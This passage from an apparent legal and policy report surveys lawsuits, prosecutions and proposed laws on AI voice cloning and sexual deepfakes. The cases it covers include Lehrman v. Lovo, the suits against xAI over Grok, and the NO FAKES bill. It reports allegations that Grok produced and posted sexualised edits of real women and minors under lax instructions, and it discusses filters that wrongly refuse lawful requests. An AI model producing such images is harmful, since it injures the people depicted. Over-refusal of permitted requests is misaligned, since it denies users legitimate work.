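Lovo is one of the four voice-cloning companies that asked Consumer Reports' testers only to tick a box. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say it cloned their voices from recordings they had sold for another purpose. In 2019 a user of Fiverr, the freelance marketplace, paid Sage $400 to read test scripts for radio advertisements and promised that the recordings would be used only internally. In 2020 another user paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings, guaranteeing in writing before he delivered them that they were for "research purposes only". Lovo's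 lawyers later identified the second user as a Lovo employee, and the actors say the first was one of its founders.

In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". They sued in a New York federal court on 16 May 2024, for themselves and for other voice actors in the same position.

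Lovo asked the judge to dismiss every claim. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether it describes a breach of any law, so nobody has proved these facts. Oetken (2025) ruled on 10 July 2025 in *Opinion and Order*.

| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | Lovo used the actors' voices in trade without written consent |
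| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it couldn't give |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo played part of it to investors |
| Copyright, for training the AI | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The actors never explained how training works |
| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright law allows imitation of a recording's sounds |
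| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors' voices didn't identify the source of a product |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no out-of-pocket loss |

Under the ruling on the clones' speech, the copyright notices that worked so well on X won't help a voice actor. American copyright law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely. A clone reading a new script is a new recording, so the actor has no copyright claim on which to base a notice.

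New York's Civil Rights Law forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the statute must exclude replicas of the living because the legislature had added digital replicas of dead people to it in 2021. Oetken rejected this because New York's courts already treated a computer-generated image as a portrait, so the legislature had no need to add replicas of the living. He also held that Lovo couldn't escape liability by giving the voices invented names.

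Oetken's view of the time limit may matter most to other victims. A claim under this law expires a year after first publication, and Lovo had published the clones well before May 2023. But a new publication starts a new one-year period, and Oetken thought this could apply because the generator keeps producing new clips in the same voices. So someone who discovers an old clone late may still have a case if people are still using it. He put off a final decision until both sides had produced evidence.

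Oetken also noted that Lovo's subscribers could be liable for using the voices without the actors' consent, which gives a business buying cheap AI narration a reason to ask where the voice came from.

The actors filed a revised complaint three weeks later, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the suit. On 27 May 2026, three weeks before the hearing, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which liquidates a company. It told the court in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that the filing automatically halted the suit. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788.

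The actors can still seek money from the bankruptcy, but the costs of winding up the company come out first, and the actors would share what is left with any other creditors. A trustee normally sells whatever a bankrupt company owns, which could include its voice models. It isn't clear whether those models include the two clones.

### Other suits over voices and performances

A similar case against ElevenLabs, a much larger voice company, ended in a settlement. Pappas (2024) reported in *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* that two audiobook narrators said the company had cloned their voices without consent and was letting customers use the clones, "Bella" and "Adam", for free. They sued for misappropriation and violation of their right of publicity, and also under copyright law's bans on breaking digital locks and removing ownership information.

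The parties in Vacker v. ElevenLabs settled after mediation in August 2025, a year after the narrators sued. It was the first settlement among 48 copyright suits against AI companies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025). Under the *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025), the narrators can't bring the same claims again and each side pays its own lawyers. The parties don't appear to have published the terms, so other narrators can't tell from this settlement what a cloned voice is worth. In May 2026, journalists and voice actors sued ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, accusing the companies of training AI on their voices (Lidgett, *Google, Meta Hit With Suits Over Use Of Voices For AI*, 2026).

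A well-known defendant with a reputation to protect may settle sooner. In January 2024 the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued the makers of the podcast *Dudesy* over an hour-long comedy special that imitated his voice. By April the makers had agreed to remove it and not to use his voice or likeness again without the estate's approval.

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded damages to a voice actor surnamed Yin whose voice had been cloned with AI. Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings and passed them to a software company. The software company turned them into a text-to-speech voice, which reached the public through a cloud platform and another firm's app. The court held that the protection of a person's voice in China's Civil Code extends to an AI voice that listeners can recognise as hers, and that owning the copyright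 did not give the media company the right to let anyone clone her voice.

The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay Yin 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The app's operator had to stop using the voice and apologise, but it owed no damages because it had not been at fault. The New York judge, by contrast, thought even Lovo's customers might be liable.

Indian performers have mostly relied on temporary orders, which a judge can grant before hearing from the defendants. The Delhi High Court granted one to the actor Anil Kapoor in September 2023. It barred 16 defendants, some of them unnamed, from exploiting his name, face or voice, with AI or otherwise, and told registrars to suspend certain domain names. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh from companies offering tools that could turn anyone's voice into his. The order is unusual because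 it covered the tools as well as the recordings. In September 2025 the film star Aishwarya Rai Bachchan obtained an order that gave Google and other companies 72 hours to take down listed links.

| Case | What the defendants copied | Main legal basis | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehrman v. Lovo | Two actors' voices | New York Civil Rights Law, contract | No judgment or payment | Frozen after two years |
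| Vacker v. ElevenLabs | Two narrators' voices | Right of publicity, copyright law | Private settlement | A year |
| Carlin's estate v. *Dudesy* makers | A dead comedian's voice | Right of publicity, copyright | Removal and a promise not to repeat it | Under three months |
| Yin's case, Beijing | A voice actor's voice | Civil Code | 250,000 yuan and an apology | Four months from hearing to judgment |
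| Kapoor's case, Delhi | An actor's face, voice and name | Personality rights | Temporary ban | First hearing |

The Indian orders come quickly because they settle little and a court can revisit them once a defendant appears. The people who get them are also famous enough for a judge to accept at once that strangers are exploiting their fame. Yin and the two actors in New York weren't widely known, but each could trace the clone to recordings that someone had paid for.

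The underwear company EBY is in a similar position to Lovo because it knew the person shown. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* describes a suit by a woman who had agreed to promote the brand. She says EBY used AI to make a version of her and posted a video in which she appeared partially nude. The scope of her agreement will presumably matter, as it did in Lehrman's case.

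### The suits against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January 2026, and other lawsuits followed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she said Grok had altered real photographs, some from her childhood, to show her naked. She had asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, and said xAI had failed to take them down.

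| Who sued | When | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | 15 January 2026 | A New York judge refused to delay a transfer to Texas (July) |
| Women in a proposed class action, San José | 23 January 2026 | The judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (by late September) |
| Three young people, two of them minors, San José | 16 March 2026 | No ruling reported |
| Jess Asato, a British member of parliament | July 2026 | Pending |
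| Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com | 18 November 2026 | Just filed |
| The states of Virginia and Oregon | November 2026 | Just filed |

Much of the American litigation has concerned where the plaintiffs may sue. xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by going to court in New York (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). In what appears to be her New York case, she asked an appeals court to stop a transfer. The trial judge thought she was unlikely to succeed and refused to stay the transfer in the meantime (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

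California judges have been less willing to send cases to Texas. In a separate privacy suit, one judge held that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not make the clause requiring suits to be brought in Texas conspicuous enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the women's class action will stay in California. A victim who has never used X or Grok should find the clause easier to contest, because she never accepted any terms.

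xAI also wanted the women in the class action to reveal their names. On 30 July a judge let them stay anonymous, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). The case was six months old by then, and nobody had decided whether xAI had done anything wrong.

The young people's case makes a more specific claim about Grok's design. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), says xAI's standing instructions told Grok to assume "good intent" when a user mentioned "teenage" or "girl". If xAI's internal documents confirm this, the plaintiffs will have evidence that xAI made a deliberate choice, which is harder to excuse than a filter's mistake. Another proposed class action accuses xAI of training Grok on sexual images that Grok itself had produced (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

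Al-Khatahtbeh says in her complaint that users asked Grok to sexualise a photograph she had posted of herself in a fur coat and hijab, and that Grok posted the results underneath. Some pictures put her in lingerie, and others removed her hijab. She reported them around 2 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that X only hid them from her and that everybody else could still see them. If she is right, a victim can't tell from her own account whether a platform has taken the pictures down, and would need to look while logged out or ask a friend.

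Asato has asked for a compliance order under Britain's Data Protection Act that would make xAI delete every copy of the images and permanently stop Grok from generating pictures of her or training on her data, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). The law on personal data doesn't require her to be famous or to prove that her face has commercial value. But to comply, xAI would have to either keep a template of her face and check each upload against it, or stop altering photographs of people altogether. An order limited to sexual images would be easier to carry out, since xAI could stop Grok from sexualising anyone.

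Virginia and Oregon filed suits in November against several of Musk's companies (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026), including SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). States have staff lawyers, and they don't have to name a victim or find one who can spend several years on the case.

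xAI has gone to court as a plaintiff too. In July it sued a man who, it says, used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). As the headline of Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out, xAI was itself a defendant over the same kind of material. The suit fits xAI's position that users are responsible for what they make. It also shows that xAI can sometimes identify an abuser and take him to court, which his victims often can't do. No ruling in that case appears to have followed.

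### Who made the picture?

Section 230 doesn't protect a service from liability for content it helped create. To decide this, American judges usually ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

A user gives Grok an innocent photograph and a request, and Grok draws the naked body. xAI can argue that the user is the author because the image would not exist without the request. According to The Verge (2026), St. Clair argues that anything Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation". She also argues that Grok is a dangerously designed product, an approach other plaintiffs have used to get around Section 230.

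Her argument seems stronger, at least for pictures on X. The photograph was lawful until Grok changed it, and Grok's account, not the user's, published the result. It is less clear who should answer for a picture that a user generated privately and then posted elsewhere, because the user decided to publish it.

No American court appears to have ruled that a generator's maker is the author of a replica a user asked for. In January, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) described the question as undecided, and the Grok rulings since then have concerned venue and anonymity. The nearest decision is about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. In March a California judge found a genuine factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the ads (Atkins (2026), in *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says*).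 Meta therefore couldn't use Section 230 to end that part of the case early, but it may still win.

Other courts have held the maker responsible without having to consider Section 230. The Amsterdam court banned xAI itself from generating undressed images, even though users make the requests. In New York, Oetken treated Lovo as having used the actors' voices, although its customers wrote many of the scripts. Lovo did not raise Section 230 against that claim. But Lovo had made and named the two clones itself, so the maker of a tool that clones whatever recording a customer uploads would have a better defence.

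### Prosecutions and seizures

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish a sexual fake of an identifiable adult if the person didn't consent, the picture isn't a matter of public concern, and the publisher intended or caused harm. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under it and received 15 years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice said he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, and that he harassed his victims with calls, messages and posts. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and others made with AI (404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

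The new Act probably accounts for little of that sentence. Its maximum is two years for publishing a fake of an adult and three for a fake of a child. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which carry much longer terms.

In Brooklyn, prosecutors have charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez with posting thousands of sexual deepfakes. The victims included celebrities, elected officials and the men's acquaintances, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Neither case appears to have reached a verdict.

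The June 2026 seizure was the first of its kind under the Act, which lets the government take property used to violate it. It covered CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* linked to hundreds of thousands of fakes. TechSpot reported that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with 4 million views a month. The site's terms invited any upset celebrity to contact its operators, then asked why she felt disadvantaged when practically every other famous woman was there too.

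Italian police had alerted the Americans and passed evidence to France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. French police arrested a suspected administrator in Nice on 10 June. American agents then used an *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Seizure Warrant* (2026) to obtain a warrant to redirect both addresses to a government notice. They didn't need the operator's cooperation, because an American company runs the central registry for .com addresses. For addresses under most country codes, they would have needed another government's help.

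Investigators choose which sites to pursue, however, and this one specialised in famous women. In all the federal cases above, the defendants or sites had published or stored thousands of fakes. A victim of one fake in a school group chat is more likely to deal with local police, who may not take up the case.

### What a lawsuit can add, and for whom

Lawsuits add little force to takedown on complaint. The Take It Down Act doesn't let a victim sue a platform that ignored her, so St. Clair and Al-Khatahtbeh have to sue over slow removal under other laws. The Indian court orders work better for removing copies because a platform that ignores one risks contempt, but a performer needs a lawyer to get an order and needs a new list of links when new copies appear.

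Rules that require consent in advance are enforced largely through lawsuits. No official checked whether Lovo or the Beijing software company had consent to use the actors' recordings before they built the clones. The actors could challenge that use afterwards because they had messages, contracts and invoices. A woman whose former partner cloned her voice from old voicemails has no such records.

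A court can also order a provider to filter, as the Amsterdam court did, though American plaintiffs have not yet obtained such an order against xAI. Providers may change their tools sooner because they fear such an order. xAI changed Grok in Minnesota without waiting for the state to enforce its ban.

American lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so whether they take a case usually depends on what the defendant can pay. That makes xAI a more attractive defendant than a sixteen-year-old classmate. Financial loss is also hard to prove. Lovo paid Lehrman and Sage $1,600 between them, and a claim for a fair licence fee might not cover the cost of a single hearing. A class action solves this by combining many small claims, but it takes years, and Lovo ran out of time first. The minimum awards in the NO FAKES bill would help in suits against companies, but the $5,000 award against an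 individual would rarely pay for a contested case unless the court also made the loser cover legal fees.

Suing an anonymous uploader adds another stage to the case. In the United States, a victim can sue "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to demand the account's details from the platform. She then needs a second company, usually an internet provider, to connect those details to a person. The case ends if either company has deleted its records or the uploader hid his IP address.

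Foreign companies can be hard to reach even when a victim knows their names. A New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, a nudify app, in October 2025. She was 14 when a classmate used it on photographs from her Instagram account. A Yale Law School clinic represents her, giving her legal help that most victims couldn't afford. But the company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers, who believe its operators are in Belarus, were still trying to deliver the court papers months later. If nobody answers, she may win by default and never collect any money. She could still send the judgment as evidence to the app's American suppliers, which might start the 30-day clock under California's AB 621.

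## How much lawful speech does each regime block?

A rule that requires hosts to remove a fake nude within two days can also lead them to remove a parody, a news clip or a genuine photograph that embarrasses somebody. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with replicas. The closest evidence comes from copyright, where hosts have acted on similar notices since 1998, and from lawsuits over state laws on election deepfakes.

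### Takedown: removal costs the host almost nothing

Under the Take It Down Act, a host that ignores a valid request risks a penalty of up to $53,088, while a host that removes a lawful picture in good faith faces no liability. Suppose a host values keeping a lawful post up at $5 in goodwill and expects the FTC to impose the full penalty for one in a hundred valid requests it ignores. Ignoring a valid request then costs it about $531 on average, so it should remove anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a valid complaint. If the post were worth $50, the threshold would still be under 9%. The figures other than the penalty are assumed, but a host would have to value a stranger's post very highly to change the result.

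Copyright notices show how people use takedown systems. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them sent by software to Google's search engine. About one in 25 targeted material that plainly wasn't the work the sender claimed, and more than a quarter raised other doubts, such as a possible fair use defence. A doubtful notice may still be valid, and a woman reporting one picture of herself is very different from a company sending thousands of automated notices. Still, a public form attracts abuse, as YouTube found with its copyright form.

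The 2024 experiment on X suggests that a host may check little before it removes a picture. The pictures that X removed as copyright violations came from an AI model, and American law generally gives no copyright in pictures that a model generated by itself, so there was probably no copyright to infringe. Together, these removals and the nudity reports that X ignored suggest that hosts remove too much where the law punishes them for leaving things up, and too little elsewhere.

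Like copyright law, the Take It Down Act punishes platforms that fail to remove content, but it has few of copyright's safeguards. It has no counter-notice and no penalty for knowingly false complaints. Before it passed, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other civil-liberties groups warned that people would use it against lawful pictures. The exemption for matters of public concern covers only the Act's criminal provisions, so a woman who protested topless at a demonstration could probably demand the removal of a news photograph that nobody could be prosecuted for posting. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself.

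Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against NCII, criticised the removal system as open to misuse, though it welcomed the new crime. Penalising knowingly false requests would address much of this criticism without giving people who post fake nudes a way to restore them.

The NO FAKES bill includes a counter-notice. Manatt notes that earlier drafts had none, which drew criticism from open-internet groups. But the bill's counter-notice process is slow and demanding, as a real video shows. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

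Suppose the bill had been law and Kohls had posted the video on 26 October, ten days before the election. Harris's campaign sends a notice, and the host removes the video the next day. Kohls files a notarized counter-notice on 28 October. The host can't restore the video until 11 November, six days after the vote, and it may choose not to restore it. The bill has no faster track for political speech.

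A counter-notice must also contain Kohls's name, address and telephone number, and a host that wants to restore the video must send a copy of the notice to the person he mocked. The loss of privacy hardly matters to Kohls, who uses his own name in court, but it would matter to an anonymous employee making fun of the boss.

### Consent: someone has to judge the exception

A consent rule without exceptions would let a convicted fraudster veto a documentary about the fraud, so every serious proposal has exceptions. Under the NO FAKES bill, film-makers have to decide for themselves before release whether their work fits one, probably with a lawyer and an insurer. If they get it wrong, a production company owes at least $25,000 per work.

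The U.S. Senate bill excludes these uses from liability:

| Use | Condition | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| News, public affairs and sports reports | The replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it | Someone who isn't a journalist reposts a fake to ask whether it's real |
| Documentary, history and biography | The replica shows the person as themselves, though some fiction is allowed | The work gives a false impression that the person really took part |
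| Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody | The use is "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" | A judge thinks the joke serves no public interest |
| Fleeting or negligible use | None | A short clip in which the replica is the whole point |
| Advertisements for any of these works | The replica is relevant to the work advertised | The advertisement sells something else |

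The documentary exclusion suits a film that viewers know is a dramatisation, but it suits a thirty-second clip from that film much less well, because on a phone the clip could pass for old footage. An AI label might help the film-maker. A label is no defence under the bill, but the bill rules out disclaimers as evidence only in disputes over coincidental resemblance, so the film-maker could still use one as evidence that nobody was misled.

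The documentary exclusion is narrower for music. If a film-maker clones a dead singer's voice for a song on a biopic's soundtrack, the exclusion applies only where the First Amendment requires it, and the film-maker can't tell in advance whether it does.

None of the exclusions apply if the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell in *Hustler* magazine. The maker of a photorealistic version of that parody would therefore have to argue that the Constitution overrides the statute.

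These problems grow if the likeness tool has to check permission before it makes anything. A tool can't tell a satirist from a harasser who claims to be one. If it accepts a ticked "satire" box as proof, anyone can use the exception to get around the rule. If it rejects the claim, the satirist needs the politician's consent. A company could have people review these claims, but a three-day review would be too slow for a joke about this morning's news. A consent rule for political satire therefore makes more sense at publication than at generation. The difficulty is much smaller for fake nudes, because a tool could refuse all of them and block very little satire.

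### Filters: refusals that nobody sees

A provider's filter can block more lawful speech than either kind of law, because a company can refuse any request it likes. Sora's rule against depicting living public figures who hadn't enrolled applied to satire as well as fraud, so a comedian couldn't use Sora to make a realistic video of a serving minister, even for an obvious joke. Courts would probably strike down an American statute that broad, but the First Amendment doesn't restrict companies.

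Even a narrow filter makes many mistakes when abuse is a small share of requests. If X had relied on Fontana and colleagues' software to refuse requests for sexualised pictures of real people, about 42% of the refusals would have been wrong. Some of the wrongly refused requests were probably for pictures of invented people, which are much less valuable than political satire.

Each wrongful refusal does less damage than a wrongful takedown. It stops one user from making one picture with one tool, and the user can usually try another. A takedown also removes a published video from its audience, along with its comments and links. But a refused request generally leaves no public record, and the laws described so far give the user no right to a reason or an appeal. The appeal rights in Europe's Digital Services Act apply to material that users post on a host, so they probably don't cover a refusal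 by a standalone generator. A company could still offer appeals, though probably more easily to a documentary studio with a contract than to millions of anonymous users.

### The argument over the NO FAKES bill

When Senator Cruz blocked the bill, he asked about The Onion and the AI pictures that President Trump shares. He, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt had already raised free speech in committee, while Alex Padilla mentioned the duties the bill puts on platforms (Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*). On paper, the bill allows both of Cruz's examples, because The Onion's fake news is plainly satire and a president's mocking picture of a rival is usually commentary.

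The answer is weaker in practice, because The Onion knows that the people in its pictures never agreed to appear and would therefore depend entirely on the exclusion. "Consistent with the public interest" is also an odd condition for satire, since courts protect plenty of satire with no obvious public benefit.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the 2025 version's removal without safeguards, its filters against reposting, and its exposure of anonymous users. The sponsors have since added the counter-notice. The filtering duty covers only copies of a reported file, but a digital fingerprint doesn't capture context. If a fact-checker posts the identical file with a caption explaining that it's fake, the upload still matches because the caption isn't part of the file.

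The foundation's strongest argument is about anonymity, because a court clerk could issue a subpoena for an uploader's name without a judge first considering whether the video was satire. The complainant must swear to use the name only to protect their rights, but that offers little reassurance to an uploader whose employer now has the name.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, generally argues that existing laws on fraud, defamation and similar wrongs already cover harmful deepfakes. Those laws work well for celebrities in fake advertisements but badly for the fifteen-year-old, who in some states has no good claim.

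Supporters reply that the bill already protects speech. MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) cites the counter-notice and the protection for news and parody, and says the bill would reduce litigation by creating one national rule. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, from the record companies' association, calls the bill "measured, vetted". The American Federation of Musicians also backs it, as do RAINN and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which work against sexual violence and exploitation (Capitol Releases, 2026).

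The claim that the bill would set one national rule is only partly right, because the bill would leave in force older state replica laws and any state law, whenever passed, on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. A satirist would therefore still have to follow the state election laws described below.

The penalty for false notices is a better answer, and at $25,000 it should make a campaign's lawyers hesitate. But somebody has to sue to collect it, and the complainant must have lied or failed to consider the exclusions in good faith. A senator who sincerely thinks a cruel video isn't satire owes nothing. Uploaders may also have to pay their own lawyers, because the alternative to the flat $25,000 is actual damages plus the legal costs of the notice's "recipient," which is the host. Congress could fix this by adding uploaders to the provision on legal costs.

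The law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, who advocate for victims, have long argued that sexual abuse online drives its targets, mostly women, out of public discussion. A woman who closes her accounts after finding fake nudes of herself also loses speech, but a count of wrongful removals would not include the posts she never wrote. This is a strong reason to accept some mistakes when removing sexual fakes. It is a weaker reason to remove a parody that a senator dislikes, since parody rarely drives senators out of public discussion.

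### What courts have decided about election deepfakes

Several American states have tried to restrict deepfakes of political candidates, and the resulting lawsuits are the best available guide to how judges may treat a broader law on AI replicas of people.

| Law | What it does | Ruling | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove or label reported election fakes | Section 230 overrides it (August 2025) | California's appeal, with briefs filed by March 2026 |
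| California's AB 2839 | Lets people sue over deceptive election fakes, and requires labels on satire | Violates the First Amendment and is too vague (29 August 2025) | The appeal doesn't appear to challenge this ruling |
| Minnesota's section 609.771 | Makes it a crime to share certain election fakes | No ruling on whether it violates the First Amendment | Minnesota has asked a judge to dismiss X's amended complaint |

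California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had responded to Kohls's Harris video by writing that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the two laws. The satire site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and X later brought their own challenges.

AB 2655 would have worked much like a takedown law. Judge John Mendez held that it treated platforms as the publishers of their users' posts, which Section 230 forbids, so he didn't decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. On appeal, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed for Rumble, The Babylon Bee and others, argues that the law would push platforms to censor political speech. It points out that platforms would have to judge whether a post was "reasonably likely to harm"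 a candidate's electoral prospects, a description that fits much campaigning. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), FIRE and TechFreedom also asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling.

Judge Mendez did reach the First Amendment question on AB 2839, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025). The law singled out speech about elections, so he applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. He accepted that California had a compelling interest. Voters in New Hampshire had received robocalls that seemed to come from President Biden and told them not to vote.

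But he found the law far too broad. It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones, which is viewpoint discrimination. Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, even if it hadn't harmed them. Privacy, copyright and defamation law already gave injured people a remedy, and the state could have banned something narrower, such as lies about when and where to vote. He wrote that a compulsory label on satire would "kill the joke". California also couldn't say whether Kohls's video broke the law, which helped persuade him that the law was too vague.

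Minnesota's law covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting begins. A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail (FindLaw). Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. Judge Laura Provinzino held that the law didn't cover Kohls's labelled parodies, since viewers wouldn't take them for real, so he could not sue. Franson could sue because she had shared an unlabelled copy, but the judge refused to block the law because Franson had waited 16 months to ask (Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026)). An appeals court upheld both decisions in February 2026. The trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with X's case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

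X sued separately in 2025. On 2 December 2025, Provinzino dismissed its claim that Section 230 overrides the law and didn't address its First Amendment claim (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X hadn't shown that the law could harm it. X then amended its complaint, and Minnesota replied that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The law has therefore survived so far without any court deciding that it's constitutional.

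California required satirists to label their work, and the judge found that this spoiled the satire. In Minnesota, the law didn't reach Kohls because he had chosen to label his video a parody. The NO FAKES bill would neither require a label nor accept one as a defence, so Kohls would still have to prove that his video was satire.

A federal replica law would avoid some of California's problems. Congress, unlike a state, can make exceptions to Section 230. The NO FAKES bill also limits lawsuits to the person shown and those who hold rights in that person's replicas or recordings. It covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. Even the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in court, conceded that AB 2839 went further than existing laws against misusing someone's likeness. The NO FAKES bill is much closer to those laws.

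The bill remains vulnerable because it awards $5,000 or more without proof of harm and applies to people who make no money from a replica. Mendez noted that exceptions to free speech usually require either harm or financial gain. A court would probably uphold the bill against a seller of diet pills but might well refuse to apply it to someone like Kohls.

### Why intimate images are different

Courts have been more willing to uphold laws on intimate images. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), discussing xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban, said the state probably had a stronger case than California, whose law covered political speech.

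The best precedent is also from Minnesota. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The court refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech, so the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the test that AB 2839 later failed. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, quotes the court's reasons. The law defined the images precisely, punished only people who shared them intentionally and without consent, covered only private speech, and had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism, medicine and education.

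Masnick uses that ruling to argue that the 2026 nudify ban is unconstitutional. The comparison weakens the case for the ban, which has no exception for consent, defines intimate parts broadly, and punishes a company for allowing a picture to be made even if nobody shares it. Minnesota can reply that a fake nude does harm before it spreads, as the women who testified to the legislature said, and that a company offering an editing service isn't in the same position as a person expressing an opinion.

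The 2020 ruling doesn't settle the matter for fakes, because it concerned images made or obtained where the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, such as a photograph sent to a boyfriend. A fake nude made from a public Instagram picture exposes no private photograph, so a court would have to find the injury in the false exposure of someone's body and in the lack of consent. That shouldn't be difficult, since the classmate suffers much the same humiliation either way. But the difference gives defendants an argument they didn't have in 2020, and it gives legislators a reason to write separate laws on synthetic images instead of just adding "or AI-generated" to an old one.

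## Which regime copes as replicas get cheaper to make?

A regime that can handle a hundred fakes a day may fail at a hundred thousand, even if the courts uphold it. The number of fakes people make depends partly on how much money and effort each one takes.

### What one replica costs

Generating a picture was already cheap in November 2023, when OpenAI charged developers $0.04 for a standard picture from its DALL-E 3 model. In October 2026, the cheapest picture on Google's price list for developers cost $0.034, or half that for customers willing to wait for bulk processing. DALL-E 3 gave developers only pictures drawn from a written description, but Google's model also edits photographs, which is what someone needs to fake a particular person.

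Video prices have fallen much further. A minute of video from Veo 2 cost $30, according to Tech.co's *Google's New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second*. An old Google price list kept by Apidog, a site for software developers, gives $0.35 a second, or $21 a minute.

| What the customer gets | Earlier price | Google's price in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | $0.04 (DALL-E 3, 2023) | From $0.017 in bulk or $0.034 at once |
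| One minute of video | $21 to $30 (Veo 2, early 2025) | From $3, or $24 for its best model at normal resolution |
| One minute of speech | No comparable figure | From $0.009, doubling in January 2027 |

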